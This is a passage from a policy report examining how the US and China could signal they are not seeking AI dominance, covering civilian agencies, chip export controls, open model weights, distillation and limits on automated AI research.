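|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | The law and budget, but not secret work or copied models | Slightly, if the agency has no weapons role | Days, by emergency order |
| Legal ban on military training runs | The law, but compliance only with inspections | Little if the military can use civilian models | Days to months, or secretly |
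| Foreign observers at civilian sites | Yes, at those sites | Yes, if they can see who uses the chips | A day, but rivals would notice at once |
| Centralised national project | Its existence, but probably not its aims | No, it may help | Days, by changing who gives the orders |

A civilian agency would be a more convincing signal if it had no responsibility for weapons, which rules out the Energy Department in its present form. The state could also appoint agency leaders with long records of restraint in using force, as Patell and Guest suggest for other posts. But if the agency supplied its excellent models to the armed forces on request, it would differ little from the companies that do so now.

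A ban on military training runs would need a threshold. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. An H100 chip working at about 40 percent of its peak speed does roughly 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, so a run of that size needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. On Epoch AI's figures, that many chips would draw around 46 megawatts, and its analysts acknowledge that they may be missing sites that draw as much as 100. The data center for a run ten times larger would be easier to find, but from above it would look like any commercial one.

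The wording of the ban would also matter. A proposed American war powers law that Patell and Guest discuss defined armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A sudden strike by AI-enabled weapons might meet neither condition. A ban that applied only to the armed forces would let a contractor or an intelligence agency train models for them. To have much effect, the ban would also have to stop the military from holding the weights of civilian models, which is a far larger concession than either government has offered.

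Foreign observers would do most to make civilian control visible. They could live near the largest data centers and check which organisations were using the chips, without access to the models. Expelling them would immediately warn the state's rivals. The state would accept some risk of espionage, and observers would learn nothing about sites they did not know existed, as Petrovsky's tour of the American laboratories showed. A state could reduce both problems by admitting observers only to data centers on a declared list that rivals had already compared with its chip supply.

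A centralised national project would put AGI development under direct government control. Hastings-Woodhouse does not take a position on whether the United States should have one, but suggests how to make it safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would develop ways to verify international agreements. One organisation could also stop more easily than several competing companies, and a foreign government would know whom to negotiate with.

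Most of these features protect against accidents, though, and a government that controlled a safe AI could still use it to dominate its rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that such a project would probably aim ultimately to reach AGI before America's adversaries. The same paper advises the project's leaders to plan how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other states' sovereignty, and concedes that this may be impossible. A Chinese official who read such a plan would have good reason to conclude that the United States expected to gain that advantage.

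Civilian managers would do little to change this impression. Rivals would see the government gathering the country's best researchers and a large share of its chips in one place, probably under much stricter secrecy, and might consider preventive action. The board could reassure them only if it could also enforce a limit on the project's capabilities and foreign observers could confirm that it was doing so.

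## How Chinese officials and experts read US chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. American officials say they want to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Officials in Beijing could also see the controls as an attempt to hold back China's economy or to stay ahead permanently. Loosening the controls could show that the United States is not seeking dominance, but only if Chinese officials see the current controls as a bid for it.

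### From a limited lead to the largest possible one

In a speech in Washington on September 16, 2022, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in some key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

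Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of equipment for making advanced chips and of chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. It cited military uses, including weapons design and faster battlefield decisions. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead was broader, because it set no point at which the lead would be large enough. Even so, a lead in chips is much less than the power to impose one's will on every rival.

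Nvidia designed slower chips that complied with the US export rules, and in 2023 the Commerce Department changed the thresholds to cover them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history from 2025, describes how later rules extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China.

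The administration let H20 sales resume that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

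The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the details in January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, would now consider each H200 application individually instead of refusing by default. Exporters had to show that American customers would face no delays, and that China would receive no more than half as many units of a product as American customers had. The bureau justified the change partly by the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

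### The rules in December 2026

Nvidia can still legally sell the H200 to China under licence, but it is not shipping it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped but did not explain why. If each chip sold for $30,000, that quarter's sales would be about 80,000 chips, roughly the capacity of the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia.

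A new rule also restricts the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates is their largest source of AI compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China. It also requires a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that no one ever enforced.

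The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A training run of 10^26 calculations would need about 38 times as many H100s to finish in 100 days. The limit therefore covers much ordinary commercial work as well as frontier training, though a higher limit might have let companies split a large run among several sites.

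Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The public can comment until January 19, so the details may change.

The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders were warm in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls open. A Chinese official inferring American aims from these events would also have to allow for disagreement in Washington. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the administration was divided over foreign chip sales. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau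 of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

### What Chinese officials say

Beijing responded to the new rule on November 17. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry made nearly the same complaint and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In June, another commerce ministry spokesperson had called national security a "pretext" for American controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

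Xi told President Biden in November 2023, according to China's account of their meeting, that suppressing Chinese technology was meant to contain China's development and deprive its people of their right to development.

The three ministry statements describe the controls as an attack on China's economy, and none accuses the United States of seeking military dominance or a permanent lead in AI. But three statements are a small sample, and they are weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe. The spokespeople repeat much the same language from month to month, and they are also addressing foreign audiences. A complaint about disrupted trade might win sympathy in Malaysia or Brazil, while a warning that America was about to gain permanent superiority would advertise Chinese weakness. Officials who privately feared American dominance might therefore make the same statements.

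Beijing's decisions about buying American chips are better evidence, because Chinese developers are short of computing power and refusing the chips leaves them with less. After Lutnick's remark about addiction, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement about the H200, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Graylin reports that Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to buy the H200, and that remarks by Lutnick suggested Nvidia had sold them none by the spring.

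A government that refuses chips it needs probably expects the seller to exploit its dependence, or wants to protect its own chipmakers. The refusal does not show that it believes the seller is close to dominating the world.

### Experts, soldiers and the public

Chinese military writers were already worried about American AI before the chip controls existed, as their reaction to AlphaGo in 2016 showed. Neither Xiao's study of that reaction nor *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* measures how the controls changed their views. Both suggest that much of the worry would remain if the controls were lifted, at least among military planners.

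Civilian experts seem to worry less about a single decisive breakthrough. Mazarr reports that most of them expect a gradual contest, which suggests that they see the controls more as a drag on China's growth than as a bid for permanent superiority. This is an inference from their general views on AI, and they might think differently about a rule aimed at "super intelligence".

Unofficial meetings between the two countries offer a few more clues. Transformer reported that one Chinese participant in Shanghai complained about Washington's language of dominance, but not specifically about chips. According to The Cairo Review's essay, officials in Beijing know the American argument about a decisive strategic advantage but have probably not thought through its implications. The essay's writer attended a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China introduced its new AI safety body, but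 this is an informed guess by a critic of the controls, not a finding from interviews. The writer has also worked with Graylin on the subject, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran matched public surveys in China and the United States and found that security-dilemma thinking was stronger in China. They did not test reactions to the chip controls. A survey that did would measure the views of people who learn about the controls mainly from Chinese media, and the leadership may see them differently.

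### Testing three explanations against the rules

Chinese observers can also compare each explanation with what the rules contain.

| What the rules do | Limit military uses? | Hold back the economy? | Keep a lasting lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all companies based in China, whatever their military ties | Only if civilian and military users are hard to separate | Fits | Fits |
| Exempt commercial recommender systems | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
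| Allow the H200 but not newer chips | Fits poorly | Fits in part | Fits |
| Cap sales at half the American total | Fits poorly | Fits in part | Fits |

The November rule's exemption for recommender systems is the best evidence that the United States is not trying to hold back China's whole economy. These systems choose which products and posts people see, and they are very valuable to Chinese retailers and social media companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted them because it considers them less of a threat to national security. A government trying to do as much economic damage as possible would have restricted them too.

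The number of buyers the rules cover counts against the military explanation but doesn't rule it out. The Cairo Review argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no army links, and that no military-linked company would put sensitive data on a foreign cloud service. The point about data is reasonable, but a company could train a model abroad on ordinary data and copy it home within minutes, and the army could then adapt it. CSET's procurement records also show that the army buys much of its AI from private suppliers. If American officials can't tell which companies will help the army, a broad rule may be the only kind that works.

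All four provisions fit a US wish to keep a lasting lead, partly because almost any restriction helps preserve a lead, as do sales of older chips that keep customers loyal. This doesn't show that the United States wants the lead in order to subjugate anyone, since it might want one for safety, for profit, or because it fears what China would do with a lead.

### The American case

American officials have long denied that the controls are meant to stop China from growing. Sullivan said in April 2023 that they covered a narrow slice of technology and were not a "technology blockade". The November rule lists dangers including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on selected targets and disinformation. Advanced AI could plausibly help with all of these, and a government that feared them would restrict chips even if it did not want to dominate anyone.

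Supporters also argue that controls gain time. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a large lead can be more cautious than one whose rival is close behind. Graylin, who opposes broad controls, concedes that in a direct conflict they might allow time to coordinate allies and strengthen defences. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that chip bans, not money, were a problem for his company.

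Graylin doubts that the controls preserve much of a lead. He reports that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models fell from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three months while the controls tightened. This shows that the controls did not stop China from catching up, but the gap might have narrowed even faster without them.

Export controls meant to give the United States time for safety work also do little to reassure China unless someone uses the time for that work. Suppose the controls give the United States an extra six months. A government that cares about safety might use those months to test its models, while one seeking dominance would keep building. A Chinese official would see the same export rule in both cases, and could tell them apart only by observing what American developers did with the time.

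Chinese critics of the controls can find evidence of broader American aims in officials' own statements as well as in the harm to civilian companies. The harm alone does not prove intent, as officials who defend the controls can fairly reply, because a rule aimed only at the army would still hurt civilian companies if both used the same chips. The statements are more direct evidence. Sullivan said he wanted the largest possible lead, and the January rule cites technological superiority. The November rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout, following an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The new wording may be little more than branding, but it invites the most alarming interpretation of a rule about cloud computing.

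### Would selling more chips reassure China?

China can easily observe chip sales, since it can count and test the chips that arrive. How well the sales signal that the United States isn't seeking dominance depends on which chips it sells. An American government that wanted dominance could sell the H200, keep the newer chips, take a quarter of the proceeds and give up little. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the sales in January by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That is a good reason to sell chips, but it would also appeal to a government seeking dominance.

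A much larger sale would be a stronger signal, because it would help China catch up. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million, a ratio of 7 to 1. If Nvidia made another 3 million H200s, each worth about one H100-equivalent, the ratio would rise to 8.5 to 1 if American companies bought them all and fall to 2.8 to 1 if Chinese companies did. The second outcome would badly set back a state seeking dominance, but a state that only wanted to do business might not mind it.

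The same sale could be dangerous for an honest United States. If China were seeking dominance, the chips would bring it closer, and a narrower gap might make both countries race harder. Strengthening a rival to reassure it makes sense only if the rival's aims are tolerable, and the United States is unsure whether China's are. Washington might prefer to offer chips in exchange for Chinese restraint, as part of a deal on the pace of AI development.

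The United States can stop new chip shipments to China within a quarter, as Nvidia's halt showed, but it cannot recall chips already running there. A buyer that doubts the supply will last therefore has reason to stockpile or to invest in its own chips. Rented compute gives China even less security, because an American cloud company could cut off a customer immediately. This makes renting safer than selling for the United States, and the cloud company can also see who the customer is, but the November rule makes renting harder.

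### Purpose, scope and end dates

The United States could easily state its purpose more clearly, so doing so would prove very little. But contradictory statements do harm, because if one official says the controls are aimed at the Chinese army and another says they protect American superiority, Chinese officials have good reason to plan for the more threatening aim. The United States could at least stop supplying evidence of that aim by dropping the language of superiority from future rules.

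Narrower controls would be a stronger signal that the United States is not seeking a decisive strategic advantage through AI. Graylin wants them limited to genuine military threats and weapons that could cause mass casualties. A government trying to hold back all Chinese AI would lose most of the controls' benefit under that limit. One concerned only with those threats would lose much less, though it would still lose something because some chips sold for civilian use would reach the army. The exemption for recommender systems is a small step in this direction, and the United States could extend it to other uses that inspectors or cloud companies can check, such as medical research.

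The United States could also lift controls on older chips automatically. The January rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was issued, and it sets fixed limits on their performance. The gap between what American and Chinese customers can buy will therefore grow as American chips improve, unless officials revise the rule.

For example, suppose the best chip doubles in performance every two years, and China can buy only chips half as good as today's best. If that limit stayed fixed, American customers would have chips eight times as good as China's in four years. If China could instead buy each chip two years after its American release, the ratio would stay at two to one. This would be close to the policy that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, under which a lead of a couple of generations was enough.

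An end date for the whole system would be a weaker signal, since a government could renew the system. Renewal would still be public, and requiring a vote in Congress would slow it down. But an end date five years away would mean little to a rival who expected someone to win the race within three years.

### China's rare-earth controls

China also has export controls, and Americans tend to interpret them much as Chinese officials interpret the US chip rules. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in electric cars, missiles and many other products. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. The Cairo Review describes the restrictions as retaliation for American controls and reports that they contributed to production stoppages at electric car companies.

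That October, Beijing announced a much broader system that would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, just as American chip rules cover some foreign products made with American technology. The commerce ministry cited national security and said eligible civilian buyers would get licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had pointed a "bazooka" at the supply chains of the free world. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April ones. The Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

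China and the United States each defend their own export controls as security measures and call the other's coercion. If car factories stopped by Chinese controls do not prove that China wants to cripple foreign industry, then Chinese AI companies struggling under US controls do not prove that the United States wants to cripple Chinese industry.

American chip controls are more relevant to a bid for dominance through AI than China's rare-earth controls, because they directly widen the American lead in compute. A halt in rare-earth exports could delay American weapons and data center equipment, but it would not give China better models, and other countries could eventually build their own refineries. China's controls are more useful for retaliating against American restrictions than for achieving AI dominance.

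The two governments could loosen their controls together, with the United States licensing chips for civilian companies and China licensing rare earths for civilian manufacturers. Each could count what arrived and stop its own exports within days if the other cheated. But the chips China had already received would keep working for years, while American factories would use up their rare earths and need more.

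## Publishing model weights as evidence against a bid for monopoly

When a state's companies publish model weights, they give rival states the models themselves, which is more direct help than selling them chips to build better ones. A government that wanted a monopoly on advanced AI would seem to have strong reason to prevent this. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, while the leading American companies publish mostly smaller ones, so China looks less interested in a monopoly than the United States. But a developer that is behind also has good commercial reasons to publish.

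### What a release contains

In November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes it as the world's largest open model. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model or train it further. The newspaper calls such models "open source" but explains that for AI the term mainly means open weights.

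Developers usually withhold much of what went into a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. But *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Nvidia publishes most of the training data for its Nemotron models, and that in October DeepSeek released the software it uses internally to run its models cheaply.

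A rival that downloads the weights gets a finished model, but not the complete method for training the next one. It also can't tell from the weights how many chips the developer has, or whether the developer keeps a stronger model for its own research. In a bid for dominance, the training method, the chips and any stronger model would matter more than the published model.

### Who publishes in 2026

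Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and overtook American ones for the first time, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

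American companies publish fewer large models than Chinese companies do. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. These figures come from Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models. In October the American company Reflection published Beam 1.0, an original 501-billion-parameter model, which Brand and Lambert consider the strongest American one under a permissive licence.

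Neither American nor Chinese developers have moved steadily towards secrecy. Meta's Llama models were once the industry standard for open AI, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company's own service. The same month, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba and Z.ai were keeping new frontier models closed because they needed the revenue. In August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max after keeping its earlier Max models closed since January 2025, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

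### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind the best models with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, its analysts took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six months if the open model must have the higher score.

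Other estimates depend on what the testers measured. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills, as did a later analysis by Epoch AI, listed in its *Open-weight models*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports results from CAISI, the American government's testing centre. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks whose questions are public, which developers can train for, with benchmarks whose questions are secret.

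| What the testers measured | Source | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter comparison |
| Cyber skills, June 2026 model | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Digital Watch | About 8 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
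| Benchmarks with secret questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The results on secret questions suggest that public tests somewhat overstate how capable open models are. All these figures also compare open models only with closed models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so open models are probably further behind the best closed models than the figures show, and nobody outside those companies knows how much further.

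### Openness as sharing and as influence

Chinese officials present open models as a benefit to the world. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" (quoted in Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua article carried by Guangming Online, describes open models as a way to close an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. But Webster notes that Xi turned next to security and control, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against them.

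American officials have not taken the release of Chinese model weights as a sign of restraint. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that openness reinforces China's industrial dominance, because wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users. In October the Department of Homeland Security restricted the use of DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement.

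The American policy case for open models is also about influence. The AI Action Plan supports them, and Brookings suggests grants and subsidised compute for open models to help spread American AI at home and abroad. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants the world to use American models whether or not their weights are public.

Still, this kind of influence is much weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. An American company can cut off a foreign customer who uses its model through the cloud, but Alibaba cannot disable a copy of Qwen running on somebody else's machines. A state seeking to dominate others would normally prefer to keep the ability to cut off access.

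### Easy to see, impossible to recall, easy to stop

Publishing model weights is the easiest of the candidate signals to observe, since a rival can download the model and test it without inspectors or satellites. It is also irreversible, because the developer cannot retrieve the copies.

A company can withhold the weights of its next model, as Alibaba did with its Max models, and owes no one an explanation. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop releases. In July, officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A draft export catalogue in October would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export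 controls* (2026), and would require approval for exports of some other frontier models. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the catalogue was overblown because open-source technology would get automatic approval. But the government could later end automatic approval.

Old models lose value quickly. Mozilla's analysis uses data from METR, a group that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months. Open models are 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If all open releases stopped for a year and nobody improved the old models, the lag would grow to 16.4 months, and closed models could handle tasks about eight times as long.

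### What publishing costs the publisher

How much a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights depends on how close the model is to the developer's best and on what rivals already have. Suppose the leading country's best model is six months ahead of its rival's best.

| Who publishes what | Rival's lag afterwards |
|---|---|
| The rival publishes its best model | 6 months |
| The leader publishes a model 8 months behind its best | 6 months |
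| The leader publishes a model 3 months behind its best | 3 months |
| The leader publishes its best model | None |

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 resembles the case in the second row. The model scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier scored 146. Two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, without publishing its weights. The margins of error overlap, but the American open release probably gave China little that it did not already have.

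Chinese releases mostly resemble the first row. A developer that trails the frontier does not help the leader catch up by publishing, and it gains a good deal, including what Webster lists as attention, investment, talent and cloud customers. Webster adds that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many users themselves. According to Taipei Times (2026), giving models away also weakens the advantage that American companies hope to gain from their huge spending on infrastructure. If China wanted to dominate the world through AI, it would have the same reasons to publish while it was behind, so its releases are very weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead.

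Qwen3.7-Max was the most capable Chinese language model on one leading index when Alibaba released it, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, and Alibaba kept it closed. Alibaba published the weights of the next version after Moonshot had drawn wide attention with the open Kimi K3. This is slight evidence that companies publish weights to catch up, but it comes from only one company, and Alibaba's motive was presumably money.

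### Who can use a published model

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to every country, but countries differ in their ability to use them. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 2.78 trillion parameters would alone fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips. Webster estimates that running the most capable open models at full capacity can require millions of dollars in hardware. Models below 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of Hugging Face downloads among models of known size, according to 华尔街见闻, and those above 100 billion account for only 1 percent. Download totals are therefore poor evidence that frontier AI is spreading.

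The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, so if both used all of it to run the same published model, the United States could run seven times as many copies. This would matter a great deal if countries used those copies to do AI research. If the United States published its best model, it would lose its lead in models but keep its lead in chips, and Chinese planners would know it. China, by contrast, gives a rival with more compute something useful each time a Chinese company publishes a model. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers build on Chinese models.

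### Distillation and how long a lead lasts

Others can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights are secret. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which requires only ordinary access to the teacher. In September 2026 American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. Reuters found that the practice had since spread from universities into industry with Beijing's encouragement, though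 government documents do not tell companies to copy American models in particular.

The importance of distillation is disputed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. A joint test by the British and American institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models at cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why.

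The writer Dan Wang, quoted in Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence unless the advantage were decisive immediately, because Chinese developers follow closely. Distillation supports his view for models that companies sell, since rivals can train their own models on the answers, but rivals can't do this with a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. If the American official is right, Chinese models might fall behind quickly once American companies stopped selling their best. A gap of four months between public models is therefore a poor guide to how long a secret lead would last.

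### A promise to publish on schedule

A state can have honest reasons not to publish a model's weights. Safeguards are easy to remove from a published model, so publishing makes any dangerous abilities available to criminals as well as governments. In an experiment listed by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that defenders can use open models too. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* counters that attackers adapt faster than hospitals do. A restrained government might well share these worries, so a rival should not treat closed weights as proof of a bid for dominance.

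A state's commitment to publish every frontier model within a fixed time would reveal more than any single release, because it would still bind the state if it later pulled ahead. Moonshot set a small commercial precedent when it launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It published them on July 27, and anyone could check whether it had met the deadline.

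Suppose a country with a twelve-month lead promised to publish each model three months after training it. A government seeking dominance would give up nine months of its lead, while a restrained one would mainly lose sales, though that loss could still be serious. Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网. Few customers would pay the higher price for a model that other companies could host three months later.

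The delay would have to run from the end of training, not from the commercial launch, or a company could avoid publishing a model by never selling it. Rivals would also need a way to learn that the model existed, such as a declared list of large training runs that they could compare with the country's data centers. The advantage from a three-month delay might grow if AI progress sped up. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a three-month lead means the country's AI can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rivals' AI can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long.

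Governments would probably insist on an exemption for models that are too dangerous to publish. These models are also likely to be the most useful for dominating other countries, so a broad exemption would give rivals little reassurance about the models they fear most. A state could instead give such a model's weights to the rival government alone. This would keep the weights from criminals but still give up the state's lead. It would be a far more convincing signal than anything either country has published, but few governments would be willing to send it.

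## Checking limits on automated AI research

A company that publishes every model it sells may still keep a better one to help its own researchers. Rival states would learn little about that research from published weights, chip counts or satellite images. A state could try to reassure them by limiting automated AI research, but it would have to show that it was keeping to the limit.

### Why rivals would care

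Suppose two countries improve their models at the same pace and one is six months ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to double the speed of the leader's research, and six months later the follower's AI does the same for the follower's research. The follower is still six months behind, but that gap now equals a year's progress at the old pace. If research sped up tenfold, it would equal five years' progress.

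The research organisation Forethought argues that the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of compute. Laboratories need chips to run experiments, and training each new generation can take months. Forethought expects both constraints to slow progress, but thinks better algorithms could keep making experiments and training runs faster. If so, a country could pull far ahead without buying more chips or building new data centres, and a cap on compute would not prevent it.

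Thomas Schelling described a similar situation in 1960, in a passage quoted in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). A country close to having an overwhelming surprise weapon may have reason to give it up, "if there is any possible way to do so", so that a desperate enemy does not strike first.

### What a state could limit

A government could cap the share of a laboratory's compute that goes to research agents, meaning AI systems that write code, design experiments and interpret the results with little supervision. A fixed share would become less restrictive over time. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, so a laboratory that kept up with that growth could run 4.6 times as many research agents under the same cap. The government would also have to decide whether the cap covered compute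 used by a human programmer who mostly accepts an AI's suggestions.

A ban on using a new model to build its successor would be stricter. It would have to cover writing code and less obvious help, such as producing the successor's training data or grading its answers. Laboratories could still use the previous model, so the ban would only hold automation back by one model generation.

A waiting period would bar developers from using a new model to build its successor for a fixed time, such as the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026. It would become more restrictive as research sped up. Suppose no useful work happens during a three-month wait. A laboratory that needs nine months to build each generation would then need twelve, so its pace would fall by a quarter. If automation had cut the nine months to one, the wait would make it four, and the pace would fall by three-quarters.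 A state that expected ordinary progress would therefore give up much less by accepting the wait than one counting on runaway progress.

Governments could also limit the speed of research directly, by requiring developers to slow down once it exceeded some multiple of its earlier speed. Safety researchers have suggested narrower rules. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, mentions a ban on using AI for AI research that could trigger uncontrolled development. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the board of a centralised American project set red lines on how much authority AI systems have in research, with more oversight as research speeds up.

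A laboratory could lift any of these limits in minutes by changing what its agents have permission to do, with no construction to alert its rivals. The benefit would take longer to build up. Three months of undetected cheating would bring three extra months of progress if lifting the limit doubled the speed of research, and 27 extra months if it made research ten times as fast.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

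The most detailed public attempt to measure automated research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

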